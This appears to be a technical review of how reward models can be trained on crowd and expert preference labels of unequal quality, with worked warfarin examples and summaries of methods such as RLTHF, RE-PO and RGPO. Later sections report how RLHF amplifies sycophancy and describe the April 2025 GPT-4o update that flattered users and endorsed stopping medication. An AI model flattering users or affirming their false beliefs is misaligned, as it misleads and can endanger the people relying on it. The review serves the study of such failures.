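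Their method treats the expert's label as the truth, and it sets a target error rate instead of a budget. The developer in the example could not reach a 5% error rate with 500 expert labels. The crowd made 1,700 mistakes, so even if every expert label corrected one, 12% of the labels would still be wrong.

Imperfect detectors raise the cost further. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes a system in which people check the labels that an AI critic flags as wrong. Ideally, the budget would cover exactly as many checks as there are mistakes, but this wasn't enough because the critic missed some. Adding a 10% buffer almost eliminated the resulting loss of accuracy in four of six datasets.

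### Finding an AI labeller's mistakes

Many developers now use an AI model for the cheap labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find which of these labels people should check. The AI labels every comparison, and the researchers train a reward model on the results. For each comparison, they then subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. A large positive difference means the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned. A small or negative difference suggests a mistake.

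The method reverses the most negative labels automatically and sends people the next most suspicious ones. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels that fit best, and repeats the process.

Xu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. Human labels on 6% of the conversations raised accuracy on new comparisons from 74.7% to 89.6%, and human labels on 7% of the summaries raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as one on a randomly chosen comparison for the conversations, and about 5 times as much for the summaries. Language models trained on the resulting labels also beat a common baseline more often than models trained only on human labels did (58.1% versus 55.7% of comparisons for conversations, and 62.3% versus 60.2% for summaries).

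The "human" labels in this experiment came from existing datasets, and no annotators took part. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the 25% of conversation labels and 20% of summary labels that did not match its predictions. The resulting labels served as the correct answers. This probably favours a method that uses a reward model to find mistakes, because a reward model could easily learn those answers.

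Choosing the right comparisons was also not enough by itself. In a version that started with a weaker AI labeller, five rounds of human labels raised accuracy on the conversations from 75.0% to 87.7% when the researchers repeated the human labels in the training data and left out doubtful AI labels. Without those two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%.

The method could make a shared error worse. If the AI labeller usually prefers a confident tone, the reward model will learn that preference, and the wrong label on the warfarin comparison will fit the model well. A correct label for response A would fit poorly, and the method might reverse it without asking anyone. Xu and colleagues guard against serious misunderstandings by having people check a sample of the best-fitting labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. A larger sample labelled by pharmacists would be more likely to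 catch an error confined to drug interactions.

### Choosing which expert to ask

Experts know different fields, so the developer also has to choose which expert labels each comparison. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four annotators who were each reliable in one part of a task and less reliable elsewhere. In the first task, the annotators compared attempts to balance a pole on a moving cart. In the second, they compared attempts to make a two-legged figure walk. Sending each comparison to the annotator most reliable on it, instead of a random one, raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on the first task and from 259 to 890 on the second.

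This is close to a best case, because the algorithm was given each simulated annotator's exact reliability on every comparison. The averages come from only five runs, and the pole-balancing results varied widely. Some comparisons fell outside every annotator's field. Avoiding these by comparing only similar attempts helped slightly with walking but hurt pole balancing, possibly because very similar attempts gave the algorithm little to learn from.

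Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the comparison and the annotator together. They use the Boltzmann model, but give each person a separate reliability β for each subject. In that model, the information one label provides about a difference in reward d is:

Information = β² × σ(βd) × (1 − σ(βd))

For a close comparison with d = 0.5, an annotator with β = 3 provides about six times as much information as one with β = 1. For an obvious comparison with d = 3, the less reliable annotator provides about 40 times as much. The more reliable annotator almost always chooses the better response, so their labels show which response is better but not by how much. The less reliable annotator makes occasional mistakes, and how often they occur indicates how large the difference is.

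This reasoning depends on annotators making fewer mistakes as the difference grows. Crowdworkers who don't know about warfarin may choose the dangerous answer just as often when the danger is greater. Their votes then measure how persuasive the answer is, so the developer should ask the pharmacist.

Liu and colleagues report better reward estimates than random selection produced, in simulations and on several preference datasets. They used one of these datasets, PRISM, to estimate real annotators' reliability, although no two of its annotators judged the same item.

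*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also accounts for the cost of asking. At each step, its algorithm either acts on what it has learned or asks a particular annotator, and it plans several steps ahead. In one simulation, it recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were most relevant. It earned more reward than algorithms that asked questions on a fixed schedule. A version that could choose when to ask but not whom usually failed to identify the best conference.

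However, the fixed-schedule algorithms always asked the middle professor, whose answers were right at most 52% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the algorithm would gain over asking the best professor on a fixed schedule.

A second simulation replaced the professors with COVID-19 tests, ranging from a $1.20 symptom survey to a $62 laboratory test. The algorithm found the best vaccine with few tests. An algorithm that never paid for a test earned slightly more reward but never learned which vaccine was best. Both simulations had only a few possible outcomes, far fewer than the answers a language model can write.

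Freedman and colleagues estimate reliability by giving everyone the same comparison repeatedly and taking the log-odds of a correct choice, which is the same quantity used earlier as a voting weight. They warn that biased estimates could make the algorithm ask some groups less often, for example if reliability scores follow seniority or cultural background. A developer can check for this by counting how many questions each group receives. Sending everyone some random comparisons also gives people with low early scores a chance to improve them.

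### Many weak labels or a few strong ones

Routing assumes that the developer has already decided how much to spend on each kind of label. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied that decision by training a language model on questions with two possible answers. Weak labels cost $0.10 and accurate ones $1, in a notional currency. The model trained on the weak labels first and the accurate ones second. The table shows the best result at each budget:

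| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

A mixture of weak and accurate labels works best at intermediate budgets. With a smaller budget, the developer can't afford enough accurate labels to teach the model the task, and with a larger one, weak labels waste money. At $257, 90% of the labels were weak, but they accounted for only about half of the spending. Using the model's uncertainty to choose which examples got accurate labels raised accuracy at that budget from 77% to 79%, and made little or no difference at other budgets.

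Larger models needed fewer examples, which favoured accurate labels. But the weak labels came from a small language model, not people, and the accurate ones came from answer keys. The dollar thresholds are therefore of little use for deciding what a developer should pay pharmacists and crowdworkers.

The clinical-trial study provides some evidence from people. Expert labels on 1,000 random summaries produced a better model than crowd labels on nearly five times as many. Crowd labels were still useful, though. With expert labels on about 1,750 summaries alone, the F1 score was 69.62, and adding crowd labels for the rest raised it to 70.60. (The precision and recall that Yang and colleagues give for the first model imply a score of 68.05, which would make the benefit larger.)

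More recent work on preference labels also favours a small amount of careful human labelling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 pairs in total, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The paper reports that human effort accounted for only a couple of percent of the final data but most of the improvement. Some of the annotators were the paper's authors, so this supports careful labelling but doesn't show that hiring people with credentials in a subject helps.

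A developer can run a pilot to look for the right balance of crowd and expert labels, training small reward models on several mixtures that cost the same in total. The test comparisons should have expert labels and include some chosen at random. If doubling the crowd labels no longer improves accuracy on that test but adding expert labels does, the next part of the budget should go to experts.

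## Training a reward model on labels of unequal quality

Once the labels are in, the developer has to decide how the training loss will treat them. The options depend on what the developer recorded about each label:

| Method | What changes in training | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pool equally | Nothing | The labels alone |
| Weight the loss | Some labels count more than others | A weight for each label or pool |
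| Soft targets | The model learns a probability instead of a winner | Several votes per comparison, or reliability estimates |
| Reliability parameters | The loss expects more mistakes from some annotators | Annotator IDs and many labels from each person |
| Separate outputs | Each pool gets its own score | The pool behind each label |
| Staged training | Crowd labels come first, expert labels last | The pool behind each label |
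| Validation only | Expert labels help choose among trained models | A few hundred expert labels |

### Pooling and the shrunken reward gap

Suppose response A's true reward is 2 points higher than response B's. In the Boltzmann model, experts with a reliability of 1 choose A σ(2), or 88%, of the time. Crowdworkers with a reliability of 0.4 choose it σ(0.8), or 69%, of the time. With four crowd labels for each expert label, A wins 72.8% of the labels. The standard loss treats them all as coming from one kind of annotator, so the gap that fits best is:

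ln(0.728 / 0.272) = 0.99

The pooled model therefore estimates about half the true gap. More labels in the same proportions would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

This kind of noise leaves A ahead of B, and the developer can partly correct for it later. Liu and colleagues show that, under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ (tau) is the strength of the penalty. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling τ, so the developer can cancel that effect by halving τ.

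That correction works only if all the gaps shrink by the same proportion. If experts label the medical comparisons and crowdworkers label the rest, a true gap of 2 looks like 2 in medicine and 0.8 elsewhere. Policy training will then favor improvements in medical answers over equally large improvements in other subjects.

Carelessness distorts the gaps differently, by limiting how large they can look. If every annotator reverses the true preference 20% of the time, as in Crowd-BT, a gap of 2 again looks like 0.99, but no gap can look larger than ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The reward model will therefore penalise a dangerous error only slightly more than a moderate flaw.

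Errors shared by many annotators can make a reward model rank the wrong answer above the correct one. Suppose 90% of pharmacists but only 30% of crowdworkers choose the correct answer about warfarin. With four crowd labels for each expert label, the correct answer gets 42% of the labels, and a model trained on the pooled labels scores the dangerous answer 0.32 points higher.

### Loss weights and soft targets

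The simplest remedy is to give each label i a weight w_i:

Loss = −Σ w_i × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If each expert label has a weight of 4, the two pools have equal influence. The estimated gap in the first example rises from 0.99 to 1.30, and the correct answer about warfarin takes the lead by 0.41. Any expert weight above 2 would have put it ahead.

Unequal weights also make the estimates less precise, because each expert's mistakes count four times. 5,000 labels weighted this way give about the same precision as 3,200 equally weighted ones, by a standard approximation, (Σw)² / Σw².

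Giving crowdworkers' labels less weight reduces their influence but does not account for their higher error rate, which a reliability parameter does. If the developer knows the reliabilities β_s and uses σ(β_s(r_A − r_B)) as the probability in the loss, training on the same labels recovers the true reward gap of 2. This works when the crowdworkers' errors are random, but not when they consistently favour the wrong answer.

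The developer can also train on soft labels. If q is the recorded probability for A, the loss is:

Loss = −q × log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) × log σ(r_B − r_A)

The reward gap between A and B that best fits a label q is ln(q / (1 − q)). If q is a vote share, the gap reflects A's popularity. If q is the probability that A is correct, the gap reflects certainty that A is better, not how much better it is. Nine independent annotators who are each right 70% of the time and all choose A would produce a gap of 7.6, even if A were only trivially better.

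Padmakumar and colleagues kept a single winner and used the votes to set a margin m:

Loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), where m = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

With n = 10 votes, the margin is 1 for a 10–0 split, 0.4 for 7–3 and 0 for 5–5. A larger margin makes the loss push the scores further apart. Even after a 5–5 split, the loss pushes the recorded winner above the other response, whereas a soft target of 50% would give them equal scores. The correlation with people's estimated preferences rose from 0.47 to 0.66 on PRISM but fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on WebGPT. Each test had only 25 comparisons.

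### Estimating reliability during training

A developer can estimate reliability at the same time as training the language model. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do this by calculating the probability that each label is correct:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here p is the current model's probability that the chosen response is better, and η is the annotator's estimated reliability. The method uses w as a soft target for the response the annotator chose. It then resets each annotator's η to the average w of their labels, or moves it gradually towards that average when training on small batches.

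At first the model gives both answers an equal chance, so p is 0.5 and w equals η. As training continues, the model's predictions affect w more. Suppose it has learned from many crowd labels to favor confident answers, and now gives the dangerous warfarin answer a 95% chance of being preferred. A pharmacist with a reliability of 0.9 chooses the correct answer. The formula gives that label only a 32% chance of being correct, so training gives more weight to the dangerous answer. The label also lowers the pharmacist's estimated reliability.

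Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model already matches the true preferences, which is a strong assumption before training has finished. In their experiments, the method raised win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark by up to 7 percentage points over four standard training methods.

Ordinary users seldom label the same comparison, but a developer can still look for signs of effort. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than careless users, who would choose it about half the time. The developer then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive. A user who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's style may be mistaken for a careless one.

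### Reversing an annotator's labels

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the Boltzmann model and calls its reliability parameter trust. A negative trust value reverses an annotator's labels. Earlier methods of this kind scored a fixed list of items, but this one trains a neural network that can score new behaviour while a policy is still learning from its scores.

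The method faces the problem described earlier, that reversing every reward and every trust value leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers deal with it by starting all the rewards at zero and all the trust values equal. The first update then works much like an equal vote, and the larger group sets the direction. They tested this with simulated annotators, using 200 random starts for each mixture:

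| Simulated annotators | Correct direction, rewards start at zero | Correct direction, large random starting rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

The starting rewards don't have to be exactly zero. When the typical starting gap was 0.5, roughly what an ordinary small network would produce, the method still found the correct direction at least 92% of the time with a reliable majority.

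Hosseini and colleagues then trained policies on four simulated control tasks, such as making a robot arm sweep an object into a hole. With three reliable annotators and one who always reversed the answer, the policy trained with their method succeeded about 85% of the time on the sweeping task. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded every time, and one trained by weighting all annotators' labels equally almost never did. Their method's advantage was smaller when the fourth annotator answered at random, because random answers harmed the other methods less than reversed ones did.

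An annotator who is always wrong can be more useful than one who guesses. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random annotators with one who was always wrong raised the average score from 263 to 533, because the method could reverse the wrong labels.

Few paid annotators are wrong about everything, though. A single trust value per annotator can't represent crowdworkers who are misled only by confident answers. Each of them would have a positive value, so their labels on the warfarin comparison would train the reward model to prefer the wrong answer.

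### RGPO

RGPO, which Huang and colleagues published in July 2026, combines reliability estimates with loss weights. It first applies the Dawid-Skene model to three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. An annotator's reliability score is their average estimated accuracy across the three labels. If a tie is the most probable true label, RGPO removes the comparison. Otherwise, it uses the more probable winner as the training label.

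RGPO then measures how strongly the annotators who chose a winner agree. Let P be the sum of the reliability scores of those who chose A, divided by the sum for everyone who chose either response. The weight comes from the entropy H, a measure of how evenly the votes are split:

H = −P × log₂ P − (1 − P) × log₂(1 − P)

s = 1 − H

weight = ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

The weight multiplies the DPO loss for that comparison. With the default setting of λ = 1, this formula gives a unanimous comparison a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one 0.50. The most disputed comparisons therefore still count more than half as much as the clearest ones. (An appendix mentions normalising the weights to between 0 and 1, which might widen the range.)

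Suppose the pharmacist has a reliability score of 0.9 and the three crowdworkers have 0.7 each. The crowdworkers account for 70% of the total score, so the comparison gets a weight of 0.56. This weight doesn't depend on which side is right, so if the reliability model selects the dangerous answer, RGPO still trains towards it, but less strongly than it would after a unanimous vote.

#### Results on MultiPref and HelpSteer2

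Huang and colleagues trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They tested RGPO with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, and compared it with training on labels that counted every annotator equally. The scores come from two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4's. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and also reports a win rate corrected for the length of answers. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult requests. The table shows how many percentage points RGPO added or removed:

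| Dataset and method | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: length-corrected | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: length-corrected | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | +1.2 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +1.4 | +1.1 | **−1.1** |
| MultiPref, SimPO | +0.7 | +2.8 | +1.5 | +16.3 | +7.0 | +2.4 |
| MultiPref, IPO | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.3 | **−0.4** |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | +0.5 | +3.0 | +1.7 | **−0.5** | +2.1 | +2.1 |
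| HelpSteer2, SimPO | +13.3 | +11.7 | +20.0 | +8.1 | +7.5 | +8.2 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | +1.3 | +0.1 | +1.8 | **−0.6** | +0.6 | +2.1 |

RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores. The other four, all with Qwen, fell slightly. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO.

Most of the largest gains came from runs in which ordinary training had gone badly. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval was 31.6% before training, and SimPO on HelpSteer2 reduced it to 12.3%. With RGPO, it was 25.6%, still lower than before training.

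The researchers tested RGPO's two parts, reliability estimates and agreement weights, by removing each in turn when training Llama on MultiPref with DPO. The full method scored 46.6% on Arena-Hard, compared with 43.7% for ordinary DPO. Removing the agreement weights lowered RGPO's score to 45.4%, and removing the reliability estimates lowered it to 42.5%, which is worse than ordinary DPO. A much simpler method, dropping the 4% of labels that annotators had marked as unsure or as guesses, scored 45.2%.

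These differences are small enough to depend on the settings. Changing λ alone moved the Arena-Hard score between 44.3% and 46.6%, with the best result at the default value. The settings list only one random seed, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs.

#### More ties and less data

Ties rose from 12% to 29% of comparisons in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues interpret this as RGPO identifying ambiguous comparisons that an equal vote would have given a winner and a loser.

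Since neither method trains on ties, RGPO used about 19% fewer MultiPref comparisons than ordinary DPO. Each pass through the data took 19% less time. The RGPO paper attributes the time saving partly to focusing on better labels, but the smaller dataset is enough to explain it.

Removing comparisons could do harm in a pool that mixes experts and crowdworkers. When two experts choose A and two crowdworkers choose B, the votes look ambiguous, although each group may be quite sure. RGPO doesn't consider who the experts are, so it may discard such a comparison as a tie or give it close to the minimum weight. Yet a model could learn the most from these comparisons about what experts notice and crowdworkers miss.

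The HelpSteer2 estimates have a further weakness because the dataset has no annotator IDs. The researchers treated everyone who supplied the first label on a comparison as one person, everyone who supplied the second as another, and so on, so the scores can't show whether any particular person is reliable. The six positions had reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70. Scoring habits also differed between positions, which the researchers take as evidence that the positions contain useful information. But the later positions might contain more of the difficult comparisons, for instance if the project asked for extra labels when the first few disagreed.

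#### Whether AI judges can show a gain by expert standards

AI judges usually preferred the answers of models trained with RGPO. Experts might not prefer them, because the three AI judges Jha tested on MultiPref agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts. Except with SimPO, RGPO's gains were at most 3 points. A change that made answers slightly more appealing to crowdworkers could produce gains of that size without making the answers better by expert standards.

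MultiPref's expert labels would allow a more direct test. A developer could hold out some comparisons on which the two experts agreed, train with and without RGPO, and count how often each model's implied DPO reward was higher for the experts' choice. Comparisons where both experts chose one answer and all the crowdworkers chose the other would be especially informative. Experts could also compare new answers from the two models without knowing which model produced them.

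### What a pooled model ranks highest

When annotators apply different standards, a pooled reward model still produces a single ranking, and it isn't obvious what that ranking represents.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

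Suppose 40% of the labels come from pharmacists and 60% from crowdworkers. Besides responses A and B to the warfarin question, a third response, C, only says to ask a doctor. Pharmacists rank them A, C, B, because C is at least safe. Crowdworkers rank them B, A, C.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct but hedged | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
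| B, confident but wrong | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| C, ask a doctor | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

The pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks A first and gives it a 58% chance of beating B, although 60% of annotators prefer B to A. Without C in the data, the model would have ranked B first, even though annotators' preferences between A and B would have been the same.

The extra response happened to help the pharmacists here, but annotators could also exploit the rule. If the crowdworkers falsely claimed to prefer C to A, A's Borda count would fall to 40% and B would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can gain influence over the model by misreporting their preferences this way.

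When a prompt has only one pair of responses, the Borda count gives the same winner as a majority vote. But a reward model generalises across prompts, so the kinds of response in the rest of the dataset can still affect its scores.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO has the same property. In one example, two groups strongly disagree about which of two responses is better, and raising a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two.

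They also describe three groups of equal size that judge summaries. One strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly favours medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO narrowly ranks medium ones first, even though no group strongly favours them.

A developer might prefer to maximise the average reward across groups, so that strong preferences count for more. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. A developer who knows which pairs of labels came from the same person can make an approximate correction. If every type of annotator labels every comparison, a DPO-style loss can find the right policy, but only by ignoring the comparisons on which the types disagree. To use those as well, the developer has to train separate reward models. *Direct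 Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for collecting preferences among three responses instead of two when the annotators' types are unknown.

Purely random noise causes much less trouble than systematic error. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking learned from pooled labels matches the ranking by average reward if the variation between annotators follows the same pattern for every response. This condition often fails in a mixed pool, because crowdworkers are more likely to misjudge some kinds of answer than others.

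### A separate output for each pool

Separate outputs for pharmacists and crowdworkers would keep the two pools' standards apart. The loss for each label uses only the output s for the pool that supplied it:

Loss = −log σ(r_s(chosen) − r_s(rejected))

A separate output for expert labels adds very few parameters to the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe a reward as a weighted sum of the features that the language model computes from the text. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 such features, so a second output needs only about 4,000 more parameters. If expert labels are scarce, the expert output can start as a copy of the crowd output, with a penalty for moving away from it.

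Separate outputs beat merged labels in the eye-disease study by Guan and colleagues. For language models, some related evidence comes from Anthropic's data, in which half the labels say which answer is more helpful and half say which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

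| Labels used for training | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with helpfulness labels on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model was worse than the harmlessness model at rejecting harmful answers and worse than the helpfulness model at recognising helpful ones. With two scores, a developer could reject any answer below a safety threshold and then choose the most helpful of the rest. For medical questions, the developer could use a pharmacist score to rule out dangerous answers and then a crowd score to choose the clearest one. The developer would still have to decide which prompts need the pharmacist score.

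When nobody recorded where the labels came from, a reward model can instead learn a mean μ and a spread s for each response. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the loss when annotators prefer A to B is:

Loss = −log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

A wide spread suggests that the labels conflict. A related version, which learns a probability for each of several possible rewards, scored the harmful answer higher on 13.4% of jailbreaks when the researchers judged each response by nearly the worst of its possible rewards. When they used the average reward, it did so on 32.1%, more often than the ordinary pooled model. The improvement therefore came from avoiding responses with conflicting labels. In a mixed pool, this would lower the scores of disputed answers, but it wouldn't show whether the experts or the crowdworkers were right.

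Other methods learn what individuals or hidden groups want. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the reward to each user instead of averaging over everyone. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for policies that can't improve for one group without becoming worse for another. These methods suit differences in taste, but on questions of fact, a model that adapts to each user could also learn that user's mistakes.

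*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model containing four small networks, called "experts", and another part that sets how much each contributes to a score. These contributions depend only on the behaviour being scored, so the model can apply different criteria to different kinds of behaviour. But it never receives annotator IDs, so it can't represent two annotator pools' opposing views of one comparison. If a pharmacist and a crowdworker disagreed about a pair, the model would make the same prediction for both.

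Yuan and colleagues trained PrefMoE on human crowd labels for simulated control tasks, not text. Its average score on six movement tasks was 83.5, compared with 77.4 for the same design with one expert network. (The paper prints 84.3, but its six scores average 83.5.) On five robot-arm tasks, average success rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%, and PrefMoE did worse on two of them, opening a door and closing a window. The text also reports a slightly lower score for PrefMoE on a maze task, but the table shows a higher one, 65.1 compared with 60.4.

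After the researchers reversed another 30% of the labels on the movement tasks, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score, compared with 74% for the single-expert version. It also scored about equally well whether the same number of labels came from 10 people or 100, while the single-expert version got worse with more people. This makes PrefMoE promising for varied crowds, but these tests don't measure whether it would give a pharmacist's judgement more weight than a common mistake.

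### Crowd labels first, expert labels last

In staged training, the reward model learns first from crowd labels and then from expert labels, using the same loss. In the earlier example, the first stage would estimate a gap of 0.8 from the crowd labels. If the second stage ran long enough, it would raise the gap to 2 on the comparisons that experts had labelled. The developer doesn't need to estimate anyone's reliability, but the length of the second stage determines how much the experts influence the model.

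Mallen and Belrose stopped each stage when performance on a validation set stopped improving, and counted the validation labels as part of the budget. The second stage helped less when the weak labels were better, because the model could learn more from the weak labels alone. They did not test weak labels from people, so it isn't clear how well the method would work when crowdworkers share a mistake. The second stage would have to correct that mistake with far fewer labels than the model had learned it from.

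If the experts label only science and medicine, the second stage may also change the model's scores on other subjects. The developer can mix some crowd labels from those other subjects into the second stage. The developer can also test the model on those subjects before and after this stage.

A developer with very few expert labels may do better to keep them all for validation, where they can help choose between training methods, loss weights or values of λ. On 500 expert comparisons, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so small differences between models may be due to chance. When many models are compared, the best scorer's measured accuracy will also tend to be too high, so the developer needs a second set of expert labels to measure it fairly.

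Expert labels used only for validation can't teach the reward model anything that the crowd labels lack. If all the candidate models score the dangerous warfarin answer higher, validation will expose the mistake, but the developer will have to add some expert labels to the training data to correct it.

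## How each choice changes what the model learns

Annotators can only reward what they notice, and a confident tone is easier to notice than a drug interaction. Once the reward model favours that tone, policy training makes confident answers more common, including wrong ones on subjects that no annotator saw.

### A small error in the labels, a large change in behaviour

Suppose crowdworkers supply 80% of the labels on one kind of medical comparison, and choose the correct answer over a confident wrong one 35% of the time. Experts supply the other 20% and choose the correct answer 90% of the time. The correct answer's share of the labels is:

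0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.46

The pooled reward model therefore scores the wrong answer higher, by ln(0.54/0.46), or 0.16. Random mistakes would only have shrunk the correct answer's lead.

If each expert label has a weight of w, the correct answer's share becomes (0.28 + 0.18w) / (0.80 + 0.20w), which exceeds 50% when w is above 1.5. The threshold rises as crowdworkers make more errors. If they chose the correct answer only 25% of the time, w would have to exceed 2.5. A weight based on the crowd's average accuracy could therefore be too low for the comparisons where it matters most, which are those that crowdworkers usually get wrong.

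A reward gap of 0.16 looks harmless, but policy training multiplies each answer's probability in proportion to exp(r/τ), so a weak penalty τ can magnify the gap. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 70% of the time before training, and the confident wrong one otherwise:

| Labels | Correct answer's lead in reward | Correct after training, τ = 0.1 | Correct after training, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
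| All count equally | −0.16 | 32% | 9% |
| Expert labels count double | +0.13 | 90% | 97% |

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result, defining sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. For a given prompt, ideal policy training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(r/τ) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Comparing the average rewards is enough when training is light, but the highest-scoring answers matter most when it is heavier.

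The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose that, of ten agreeing answers, nine would each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is crude flattery, would win only 1% of the time. The average reward for agreeing is then 0.09 below the reward for the correction, but at τ = 1 the average of exp(r/τ) is 35% higher for agreeing. Training would nearly eliminate the crude flattery and make the nine subtler answers more common, whereas a developer who had checked only average rewards would expect agreeing to become less common.

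Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When they generated several new answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

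### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists replies that users reported, including one that endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

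The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Adding a signal can weaken the main signal's influence even if the main signal itself stays the same. For example, if the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher, the honest answer gets the higher combined score only if user ratings make up less than a third of the total weight. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

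These raters were users, not hired crowdworkers, and a thumbs-up isn't a preference label because it rates one answer without comparing it to another. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the sycophancy in combination, so we can't tell from this case how much of it came from user ratings.

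Before the release, users in a small trial liked the new model and OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers specialised in how OpenAI wants its models to behave, not in medicine or psychology, and some were more worried about tone than about flattery. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. It sided with the users, and later called that the wrong decision.

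The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the trial too.

### When the person who asks also labels

People who label answers to their own questions may be especially likely to reward agreement. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture. Someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, whereas a separate annotator may not have that belief.

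Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured the preference for agreement in three datasets. An AI grader judged how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one:

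| Dataset | Annotators | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers told to imagine they wrote the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

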